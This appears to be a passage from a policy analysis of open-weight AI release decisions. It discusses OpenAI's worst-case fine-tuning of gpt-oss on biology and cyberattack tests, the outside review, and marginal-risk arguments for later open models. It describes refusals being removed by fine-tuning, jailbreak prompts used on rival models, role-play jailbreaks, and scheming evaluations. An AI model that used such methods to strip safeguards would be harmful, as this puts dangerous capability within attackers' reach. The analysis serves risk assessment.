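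| Tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile); 80% (consensus) | Between the two expert scores | Between the two; one point above o3 in the study | Between the two; highest in the model card | Between the two; Kimi K2 level with fine-tuned gpt-oss |
| ProtocolQA | 42% (median); 54% (consensus) | Below 42% | Below 42%; slightly above DeepSeek R1 | Below 42%, but highest | Below 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below 36.4% | Below 36.4% | Below 36.4%, but highest | Below both versions of gpt-oss |
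| Hacking challenges, college level | None | Second to o3 | Not scored, because it trained on them | Highest | Not tested |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | None | Within the margin of error of the fine-tuned model | 3 points below o3 | Highest | Not tested |
| Simulated networks, no hints | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

Fine-tuning helped most on the long-form questions. The released model scored zero on them because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts. Part of this gain came from the model no longer refusing, and part from added ability. On ProtocolQA, the model still scored below the experts despite training on extra protocol data. Having several copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer did not help on the tacit knowledge test, the only test for which the researchers report results for this method.

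Wallace and colleagues used jailbreak prompts to get past the other open-weight models' refusals, but did not fine-tune those models or give them the same browsing tools. They acknowledge that their results therefore underestimate how dangerous those models could become. To get some idea of the effect of browsing, they also tested Perplexity's Deep Research, apparently built on DeepSeek R1 with web access. In a like-for-like comparison using the released gpt-oss without browsing, at least one of the other models scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

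The researchers also tested whether filtering the training data had made gpt-oss worse at biology. Before pretraining, OpenAI had removed hazardous biological material and roughly halved the amount of several other biology datasets. It had not halved them for o4-mini, a hosted model about as strong as gpt-oss on general tests. After the researchers used the same training to remove o4-mini's refusals, the two models were also about equal on biology. The researchers inferred that an attacker might gain little by putting the missing biology data back. The result also suggests that halving the data gave little protection. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot settle either point, and elsewhere in the study the researchers say that restoring the filtered documents might still raise the model's scores.

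### Training for cyberattack

For the cyber arm, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. The model worked in a Linux terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that contained solutions. The researchers trained on high-school, college-level and uncategorised challenges, used a separate public benchmark to decide when to stop, and held back the professional-level challenges for the final test. OpenAI ran the model on each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12, which is Meta's pass@10 measure with 12 attempts instead of 10.

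The second test was harder. The model had to plan an attack and chain several steps together without help in each of five simulated networks. No model completed any of the five. The study implies that models had some success when the testers supplied a rough plan, but the model card reports none.

Fine-tuning raised the professional-level score by less than the margin of error. Wallace and colleagues explain that most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and from browsing, neither of which helped here. The original model never refused the cyber tests. Even after training with the browser, the model did not try to browse in 74 per cent of attempts, and browsing gave it useful information in only 4 per cent. Most failures had little to do with hacking. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, or gave up too early on approaches that were working.

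The researchers also tried training the model on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and having it generate several possible next steps and choose the best. None of these methods added more than four percentage points.

They then asked how far an attacker could get by trying repeatedly. The formula behind Meta's pass@10 trigger, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* for *k* attempts, assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice a model tends to fail the same way repeatedly, so they replaced *k* with *k*^α, where α reflects how similar the attempts are. Fitted to the scores, this formula gave 367 as the number of attempts needed to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges. The researchers acknowledge that the estimate is crude, and the caption of the accompanying chart gives the target as 50 per cent instead. They think an attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source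 code for flaws on their own machine, but probably not when trying to stay unnoticed on someone else's network.

### How the scores became a verdict

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in cyberattack. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas, and the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally scored at or below o3, so it should be below High as well. The comparison is cautious in one respect, because only gpt-oss had special training for the tests.

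The argument compares gpt-oss with o3, then o3 with the High threshold, and the margin at each step differs between the areas. In cyberattack, the gap between gpt-oss and o3 was small. Their professional-level scores differed by 3 points, and OpenAI described the results as comparable to o3's. But the gap between o3 and High was wide, since OpenAI's most capable released models were still "well-below" that level in the study. The verdict on cyberattack would therefore stand even if gpt-oss had matched o3.

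In biology, o3 was close to the High threshold, according to METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and reviewed OpenAI's method. In July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a hosted product that browses and uses software for its users, as High in biology. In tests that the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio ran with OpenAI, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1 with browsing by 3 to 5 points.

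Wallace and colleagues present their results as one input to OpenAI's decision, which also takes account of threat models and available safeguards. They conclude that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing it. They also warn that developers should consider absolute danger as well as marginal risk, because several releases that each add a little could together carry open models past the High threshold.

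OpenAI's researchers list reasons why they might have missed some of the model's ability. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, such as a lack of examples of previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were basic, and other researchers had improved results by splitting a task among several agents. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results had margins of error several points wide. The researchers also considered only test scores, though a model's tendency to invent facts or the ease of fine-tuning it might matter too.

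*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* later changed the wording of its conclusion. In the August 2025 abstract, the results "contributed to our decision to release the model". In the abstract for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, they led the researchers to believe that the net new harm from release is "limited". The later wording leaves out the company's decision and makes a claim about real-world harm, for which the study's evidence is mostly benchmark scores.

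### What the outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI asked for outside comments on the method from METR, SecureBio, and Daniel Kang, a computer scientist who has published on AI agents that exploit software vulnerabilities. They saw an early draft of the study and private details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. SecureBio also ran its own tests, including manual probing of the model. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found that the fine-tuned model was generally stronger than an unmodified DeepSeek R1 but had less reliability and depth than o3. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI ran those comparisons itself.

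METR published its own account in October 2025, under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the text. According to METR, the review did not change its conclusions, but OpenAI asked it to remove one passage. The passage compared the published study with an earlier draft, in connection with METR's request for clearer criteria for High. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. OpenAI's request may have been routine, but it concerned the subject on which METR had the most serious doubts.

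OpenAI kept the review narrow and would consider only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the elicitation or the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days with obtainable data. METR saw only results from a fine-tuned o4-mini before making its recommendations, because OpenAI ran the gpt-oss experiments afterwards. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall abilities or give an opinion on whether OpenAI should publish it, and OpenAI did not ask it to judge whether the criteria for High were the right ones.

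METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. They asked OpenAI to:

- check that ProtocolQA gave reliable scores
- fine-tune on data more like ProtocolQA
- plot how scores changed with more computing per question
- spell out the resources of the attackers it had in mind
- separate failures due to refusal from failures due to lack of ability
- publish clear criteria for High and justify them

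METR counts the first five recommendations as done. The check on ProtocolQA revealed that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, which made the models look more dangerous than they were. OpenAI fixed the test and retested every model. METR's advice also led to the artificial protocol errors written by o3, which made the fine-tuned model a stronger test.

OpenAI told METR that it had adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR's table adds up to eight, and the ninth may be the one METR considers partly done. Across all three reviewers, OpenAI reports 22 recommendations, 12 of them urgent, and says that it acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. These totals do not quite fit, since subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, leaves the other two reviewers with five recommendations in total but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have grouped or labelled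 some of them differently.

OpenAI gives reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations. One was to have every test let the model generate several options and pick the best. OpenAI had tried this in some of the cyber tests and expected little more from it. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that no other test gave the same information.

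That second refusal mattered because the verdict on gpt-oss depended on the verdict that o3 was below High. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Without ProtocolQA, OpenAI would have had a much harder time explaining why o3 was below High. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added during the review, gives some independent support for both verdicts, because o3 and gpt-oss fell short of the experts there too.

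In the third rejected recommendation, a reviewer asked OpenAI to estimate how well an attacker could do by using a strong hosted model for the harmless-looking parts of a project and an open model for the parts the hosted one refuses. OpenAI replied that its hosted models already answered nearly all the test questions, since most are harmless, so the estimate would show little about real malicious tasks. That describes the tests fairly, but the danger from combining models remains unmeasured.

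METR remained concerned about the criteria for High because OpenAI had not published which expert baselines a model must beat to count as High in biology. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR would prefer published thresholds that stay the same across models. As a compromise, it suggests that OpenAI could update the thresholds regularly but show them to the public or to reviewers before running the tests.

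The choice of baseline can change the result. On the tacit knowledge test, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, at 63 per cent, but none beat the experts' consensus answer, at 80 per cent. A company would see a warning sign if it used the first figure but not if it used the second. The study describes the 54 per cent baseline on ProtocolQA as the 80th-percentile expert score, while the model card describes it as the consensus score. An outsider cannot tell how close gpt-oss came to the threshold without knowing which baselines OpenAI used.

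### Where the inference could fail

**The attacker might have more money or better data.** A national weapons programme could spend far more than seven figures and has specialists that OpenAI lacks. METR's less sinister example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publishes the result, which others could then build on. METR did not assess this case because OpenAI had excluded actors with more resources than its assumed attacker. However, better-resourced actors have other options, such as training their own models, and a state's experts would gain less from gpt-oss than a novice would. OpenAI's definition of High in biology is about novices. The assumed attacker is already a generous upper limit on what novices could do themselves, but they could exceed it if somebody more capable did the work and shared it.

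The tests might not measure the danger, because none of them involved a novice doing laboratory work. A model could fail to find errors in written protocols and still help a beginner by patiently explaining basic techniques, or it could pass every written test and be of little use to someone with poor laboratory skills. The gpt-oss models cannot process images, which limits their practical value, as OpenAI points out, but a user could still describe a photograph of a failed experiment in words.

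Comparing gpt-oss with o3 does not solve the problem, because OpenAI had judged o3 below High partly from the same kind of test, and any important gap in the tests would affect both models' results. An uplift study like Meta's would have provided a different kind of evidence, but it would have taken longer. A developer could also combine an uplift study with worst-case fine-tuning by giving volunteers the fine-tuned model, though it would then have to control access to a model it had deliberately made dangerous.

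**Some of the tests were too easy or too hard to separate the models.** All the models in the comparison could put together information on every stage covered by the long-form questions, so that test is little help in judging which is more dangerous. OpenAI had stopped reporting high-school hacking challenges for the same reason. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks, so we can't tell from those scores whether a model was close to succeeding or far from it.

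OpenAI ran 30 trials for each network, and none succeeded. A model that succeeds in 9.5 per cent of attempts still has about a 5 per cent chance of failing 30 times in a row. An attacker with such a model and 12 attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The true rate was probably much lower, since the models failed on all five networks and, according to the model card, failed even with hints. But a developer who wants to rule out rare successes needs more than 30 trials per network.

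TroubleshootingBench has a similar weakness. Its expert line, the 80th percentile of expert scores, is 36.4 per cent. That equals about 19 correct answers out of 52, and each question is worth almost two percentage points. Because only 12 experts took the test, the line depends on the scores of three or four people. A different 12 experts could have put it several points higher or lower.

**Attackers could get better tools later.** Worst-case fine-tuning estimates *g*, the ability that others manage to add to a model, based on what a skilled team could do in the summer of 2025. The developer needs the largest value that *g* will ever reach. This problem affects the cyber results most. Since gpt-oss mostly failed because it managed its time poorly and used tools clumsily, a better program for keeping an agent on task could raise its scores without any training in hacking. The researchers'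 own attempts at this brought only small gains, and the weaknesses may lie too deep in the model for outside software to fix, but they tried only a few simple designs.

Training data could improve as well. OpenAI used o3 to write the artificial protocol errors, and a later attacker could use a stronger model. SecureBio's later tests give an idea of how much hosted models have improved. The fine-tuned gpt-oss and o3 were both tested on 101 text-only questions from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Human experts average about 22 per cent on the full test. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's 2026 model scored about 54 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test. A high score does not prove that the model would teach well, and its safeguards should block much of what an attacker would want. If those safeguards fail, though, the attacker might do better to use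 the stronger model directly, and gpt-oss would then add little.

### Later checks

Other developers have adopted the method. Meta's April 2026 rules require the company to train a model further in the dangerous subject before publishing the weights, and Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study on Inkling, its 2026 open-weight model. This shows that developers find the approach workable, though a company testing its own model has the same interest in a reassuring result as OpenAI had.

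Outside researchers can repeat only part of OpenAI's study. They have the gpt-oss weights, can run the public hacking challenges and can fine-tune the model however they like. But OpenAI kept the fine-tuned models, its training system and some of the biology data and tests private. A higher score on a different biology test would show that gpt-oss can do more than some people thought, but not that it reaches High, because the threshold is unpublished. It would be more useful for a group with no stake in the release to fine-tune the model independently and compare its results on the original tests against the thresholds, but that would require OpenAI's cooperation.

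The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2025 that open-weight models lagged the best closed ones in cyber ability by 6 to 10 months, and its 2026 measurements showed a narrower gap. AISI cautions that these findings do not predict whether future open models will repeat the recent jumps by the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. o3 is therefore no longer a useful comparison for the cyber ability of a new release candidate. OpenAI could rely on it in 2025 because the best models were all far below the High threshold, so a small gap between gpt-oss and o3 did not matter. A developer whose comparison model is near or above the threshold has to measure the gap between that model and its own, using tests that can tell the two apart.

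## Comparing the candidate with models already public

Comparing gpt-oss with rival open models was one factor in OpenAI's release decision. In July 2026, Thinking Machines made such a comparison its main reason for publishing the weights of its Inkling models.

Both companies were estimating marginal risk. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extra risk of deliberate misuse that open models bring, compared with closed models or older technology such as web search. They argue that researchers disagreed so sharply about open models partly because they made different comparisons without saying so. For example, an open model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but so can the internet, so accuracy alone does not show that the model adds danger.

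For each type of misuse, they want an analyst to:

1. describe the attackers, their resources and their method
2. estimate how much of the harm already happens without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. gather evidence of what open models add
5. consider how defenders could adapt, perhaps by using the same models
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They then worked through two examples, and rated the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new models too. They rated the risk from fake sexual images of real people as considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open image model can be fine-tuned on one person's photographs, and almost anyone can then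 use it.

The low rating for software flaws depended on two stated assumptions, that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both were reasonable in February 2024, but a developer citing the result in 2026 has to check them again.

### The argument and its premises

The case for releasing a model on marginal-risk grounds has three premises:

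- A developer should count the harm that its release adds, and leave out harm that would have happened anyway.
- People can already download models that are as good as the candidate at the harmful task.
- An attacker who could not get the candidate would use one of those models, with about the same result.

If all three hold, publishing the candidate adds little harm. Let *S* be the set of models already public and *H(S)* the expected harm with those models available. The marginal risk of releasing a model *m* is *H(S + m) − H(S)*. According to the argument, this difference is close to zero if something in *S* matches *m*. Nobody can measure *H*, so developers compare test scores and treat equal scores as a sign that the difference is small.

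Some people would reject the premise about responsibility because they think knowingly supplying an attacker is wrong even if someone else would have done it. But a developer trying to prevent deaths has good reason to care whether withholding the model would prevent any.

The answer also depends on what the developer compares the release with. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with the present state of the world and with other options, such as offering the same model only through an API. A candidate could add almost nothing to existing open models and still be much riskier as a download than behind an API. The API comparison suits a developer that could choose a closed release instead. That developer would have to estimate how much misuse its hosted safeguards would stop, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed release is safe.

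### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines published Inkling on 15 July 2026 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and explained why in an essay on 31 July. The model has 975 billion parameters, with about 41 billion active at any moment. It accepts text, images and audio, and produces text. A smaller version, Inkling-Small, followed.

Thinking Machines Lab says neither model was among the most capable available, so it mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. Its internal tests had three parts. The first tested what the model knew about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattack, and whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered harmful requests more broadly, including tasks in which the model used software tools. The third paired harmful prompts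 with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, as text, images and audio. The company reports that Inkling's results were similar to those of other open models in all three.

Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before release. FAR.AI tried to bring out dangerous abilities in weapons and cyberattack, and Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model knew it was being tested. Scale AI tested for general violations of the developer's policy, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, for instance about suicide or eating disorders. Only FAR.AI's work bears directly on the hazard thresholds in biology, chemistry and cyberattack.

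Thinking Machines ran a fine-tuning study to estimate how dangerous others could make its model Inkling. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) also describes versions with refusals suppressed, which the company used to estimate the model's underlying ability. The company concluded that Inkling did not present a risk of material uplift beyond what open-weight models already offered.

Inkling's general scores make this plausible. It trailed GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June, on every reasoning and coding test in the model card. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of real software repairs, it scored 54.3 per cent against GLM-5.2's 62.1. But a model with average general scores can still be unusually good at biology. The card reports general scores in detail but describes the weapons and hacking results only in words, so readers cannot see how wide the margin was.

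The one remaining weakness the company found is that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play. It advises businesses to filter the model's inputs and outputs. These filters should protect the customers of businesses that use them, but they do nothing to stop an attacker.

Thinking Machines calls a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous-capability frontier "important but not sufficient". The frontier is the best performance on dangerous tasks that people can already get. A model behind it could still put harmful ability within reach of more people, so the company considered whether Inkling's multimodality, customisability or accessibility could make harmful ability meaningfully easier to use.

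The model card offers some evidence on each. Image input could help a novice in the laboratory, but Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, open models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, already accepted images and scored higher than Inkling on a standard visual reasoning test. Audio input seems newer, since the card gives no audio scores for any open rival, but it seems unlikely to help much with a weapon. Even in compressed form, Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, so it can't run on a home computer but can run on rented machines. Customisation is the most worrying of the three, because Thinking Machines was marketing Inkling as a good model to customise.

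### Where the baseline stood in late 2026

Inkling's assessment used other open models as its baseline, which changed quickly over the summer. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body.

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI looked for the closed model whose results each open model matched on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks. Barry, writing for the research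 organisation Epoch AI, also estimated the gap in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, using an index that combines cyber tests.

| Tester | Open model | Subject | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
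| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber overall | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber and biology | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, both ahead of it | A few months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber overall | The best closed models of 6–7 months earlier | 6–7 months |

The estimates agree fairly well, but a lag measured in months can hide a large gap in ability. If the best closed models improve at a rate *r* and open ones trail by a time *L*, the gap in ability is roughly *r × L*, so it widens when closed models improve faster, even if the lag stays the same. The gap widened in this way in spring 2026. On ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws in the code that runs JavaScript in Chrome, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent and Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model released in April, at 57 per cent.

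The evidence is much thinner in biology. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other subjects from its cyber results. CAISI's biology test measured how often and in how much detail GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions, but not whether the answers were correct. Of these estimates, only SaferAI's covers biological ability. A developer whose candidate is near a biology threshold therefore has little to compare it with unless the developer tests the rival models itself.

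SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks it was given. CAISI's results suggest that wording matters, since GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an exploit step by step. This difference hardly matters for open weights because, as CAISI notes, users can remove the refusals.

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July, one day after Inkling's release, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2. CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier was three points lower, so small differences on this test mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most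 serious result, on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

Kimi K3 also attacked The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, which takes a human expert about 20 hours to break through. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest closed models, but it completed all 32 in one of its ten attempts. The institutes list four earlier models that did this, all of them closed. Meta's example of a "high" cyber result also has a success rate of one in ten, but it requires the model to trigger no alerts, and The Last Ones has no defensive software to raise them.

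Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, saw a similar jump. In its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GLM-5.2 solved none of a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, often completing the early stages and then failing to continue. In its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Kimi K3 was much better at keeping track of its progress and recovering from setbacks. Neither model solved any of Irregular's hardest research problems.

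GLM-5.3 followed in August, scoring 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench by Z.ai's own measurement. Later in the year an open model from DeepSeek completed an average of 73 per cent of the tasks in two simulated company networks built by the testing company Vals. OpenAI's Daybreak, which only trusted partners can use, completed 81 per cent, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. The models were following multi-step instructions, so the result is weaker evidence of what they could do without guidance.

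Meanwhile the best closed models moved ahead again. AISI's Zero Energy network runs automated security software and has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. If open models stay four to seven months behind, one could match this result in the first half of 2027, though the lag may not hold.

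### What Chinese developers do before they publish

Most of the baseline models come from Chinese companies, so those companies' release practices help determine what other developers compare their models against. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI governance, found that safety practices differ greatly between developers and that there is no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model openly.

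CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results of its own for cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking when it released GLM-5.2. Moonshot had set the release date for Kimi K3's weights before the British and American results appeared. It published the weights afterwards, with a technical report and a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Mindgard, a security company, told CBS News that it had warned Moonshot about a jailbreak of Kimi K2.6 that produced weapons instructions, and had received no reply.

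Z.ai changed its practice with GLM-5.3, publishing the model's cyber scores at launch and holding back the weights for two weeks. According to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model card has a section on "emergent cyber capability" which states that the skills had developed faster than expected. Z.ai also dropped the permissive licence it had used for GLM-5.2. The new terms include a security review by Z.ai for some large companies that host the model, according to IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026). The review may help Z.ai keep track of legitimate hosts, but it cannot stop someone who ignores the licence.

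Chinese researchers outside the companies also publish risk tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, covers dangers including cyberattack and self-replication and proposes ways to reduce them. Official attitudes are mixed. According to The Wire China, President Xi Jinping spoke in Shanghai the day after Kimi K3's launch, where he urged the audience to encourage open source and also warned about how fast AI was advancing.

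### Does each release justify the next?

Judging each release by its marginal risk can let harm build up over successive releases. If every developer publishes a model only when it adds less than some small amount of harm, *ε*, beyond that of the models already public, the total harm added after *n* releases can approach *n × ε* even though every developer has followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warned of this in their study of gpt-oss.

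The ExploitBench scores show how fast the steps can add up. Kimi K3 was eight points ahead of GLM-5.2, which its developer could have described as a modest gain. GLM-5.3 was another 22 points ahead of Kimi K3. The best open score had more than doubled between 16 June and 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights. (The last score is Z.ai's own, but the figures quoted beside it for the two older models match the official ones.)

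Supporters of the reasoning can reply that companies patch their software between releases, so the harms do not simply add up. This holds only if releases are far enough apart to leave time for patching. In October 2026 a wave of serious software flaws came to light. Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, described it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. He cited reports that emergency response teams were overstretched, though he also thought this might be the system working as it should. The wave does not show how much open models contributed, but it suggests that defenders can adapt to new abilities only so fast.

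A developer can also reply that holding back would not stop the sequence of releases, since others would keep publishing. Whether that is true depends on how much one release speeds up the next. Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of Inkling's training, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). Each strong open model gives other developers material for training their own, so a developer that publishes also helps raise the baseline it will cite to justify its next release.

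A fixed baseline, like the one OpenAI uses for biology, would show how small gains add up across releases. A developer could report two comparisons, one with the best current open model and one with the open models of, say, two years earlier. If the gain over current models is small but the gain over the older ones is large, the developer needs to justify the larger gain as well.

### The least careful developer sets the baseline

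A marginal risk assessment compares the candidate with every public model, including those released without safety tests, so a company that skips its tests raises the level of risk that more careful companies may match. Meta's old "uniquely enable" test shares another flaw with this approach, which is that two companies with equally dangerous models could each cite the other's model to justify releasing their own.

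An attacker will download the most useful model whatever its publisher's standards, so a careful company that left GLM-5.2 out of its comparison would overestimate how much harm its own release would add. OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases relies on this reasoning. The clause also requires the company to remain more protective than its rival, which marginal-risk reasoning alone does not require.

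Still, a developer can only rely on a rival's model if that model is as dangerous as the candidate, which takes work to establish. AISI did not tune its methods to the open models it tested, and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. Underestimating public models is the safer mistake because it makes a new candidate look more dangerous by comparison. A developer that tested its own candidate lightly and its rivals thoroughly would make the candidate look less dangerous, and readers could not tell unless the company published both methods.

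The comparison should also leave out models whose weights have been promised but not released. Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3 by 27 July. A company that released a similar model on 20 July because Kimi K3 was coming would have relied on a plan that Moonshot could still change.

### Equal scores, unequal danger

Thinking Machines was right that a model can add risk without being more capable, most clearly by being cheaper to run. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimated an average cost per task of $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro and $12.50 for the closed Opus 4.5. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make about 45 times as many attempts with DeepSeek, a difference that a test giving every model the same number of attempts would not measure.

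Model size matters too. If a developer matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability in a model that ran on a laptop, the best open score would not change, but many more people could use that ability in private. Better instructions, support for more languages or software that installs the model automatically can also make a model easier to use.

A developer can account for all of this by giving each model the same budget, hardware and operator, instead of the same number of attempts. This makes the tests longer and more expensive, and a novice study would be the best way to measure convenience. The objection is valid against the way developers usually estimate marginal risk, but not against the concept itself, because *H* already includes harm from convenience.

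### A better starting point for fine-tuning

Thinking Machines described Inkling as a good open-weights base for customisation while admitting that it was not the strongest model, in a passage quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI. Two models with equal scores on release day can respond very differently to further training, and a developer that compares only the released versions would miss this difference.

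Further fine-tuning can greatly increase a model's capabilities, as Z.ai's own models show. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2 further, without a new pretraining run or a change of architecture. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but had not planned for it to improve so much at exploiting them.

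The weights of GLM-5.2 had been public for two months by then. Anyone with Z.ai's skill, data and computing power could have produced the same gain, and the June test results would not have revealed it. Few outsiders have those resources, so this case is a poor guide to what a criminal group could do. But it shows that a marginal-risk estimate based on the released model can become badly outdated without any new pretraining.

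Worst-case fine-tuning allows a fair comparison only if the developer gives the rival models the same training. OpenAI did not do this for gpt-oss, so its study could not show which model was the best starting point for an attacker. Even with equal training, the comparison covers only one team's methods. A developer that advertises its model as unusually easy to adapt should assume that attackers will also find it easy to adapt.

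### When an equal model is already public

These objections narrow the argument for release but don't refute it. Suppose a candidate matches a public model on the dangerous tasks, costs about as much to run, gains about as much from fine-tuning and accepts no new type of input that matters. Attackers can download the public model today and keep it indefinitely, so withholding the candidate would barely reduce what they can do, while researchers and businesses would lose whatever it does better.

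The losses from withholding a model can include safety. A security team might prefer a model that an American company has documented and tested over an equally capable one whose developer published no safety results. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework has no way to weigh such benefits against the risks and does not count the losses from withholding a model. Showing that the marginal risk is low therefore removes an objection to publishing, but the developer still needs reasons to publish.

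The conditions are strict, though, and a closed model cannot meet them. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but Anthropic could still restrict or withdraw Opus 4.6. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly disagreed with the July letter supporting open weights and doubted that open weights make it easier to develop safeguards.

### The first open model over a threshold

Marginal-risk reasoning gives very little support for releasing the first open model over a hazard threshold, because people cannot already download an equally able one. The developer has to compare the candidate with closed models, existing tools or open models below the threshold. Compared with those weaker open models, the release adds everything the threshold was meant to guard against. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that their framework does not account for risks nobody has thought of, and those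 are more likely with an ability that has never been freely available.

GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of cyberattack ability. The next best open model in the comparison, Kimi K3, scored 32.2, so Z.ai could not have described GLM-5.3 as a small addition to what was already public. The closed models Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, at 78.0 and 76.5, but their developers hosted them and kept control of them.

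A developer might still argue that an equally capable open model will arrive soon. If that model would have appeared *L* months later, and the ability causes harm at a rate of *h* a month, publishing now adds about *h × L* of harm in total. This is a better argument than claiming that the release adds nothing, but it is much less certain, because the developer has to guess *L* and its own release may prompt others to publish sooner. If several developers are each waiting for someone else to publish first, the other model may not arrive at all. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that even a company that usually publishes quickly may hesitate.

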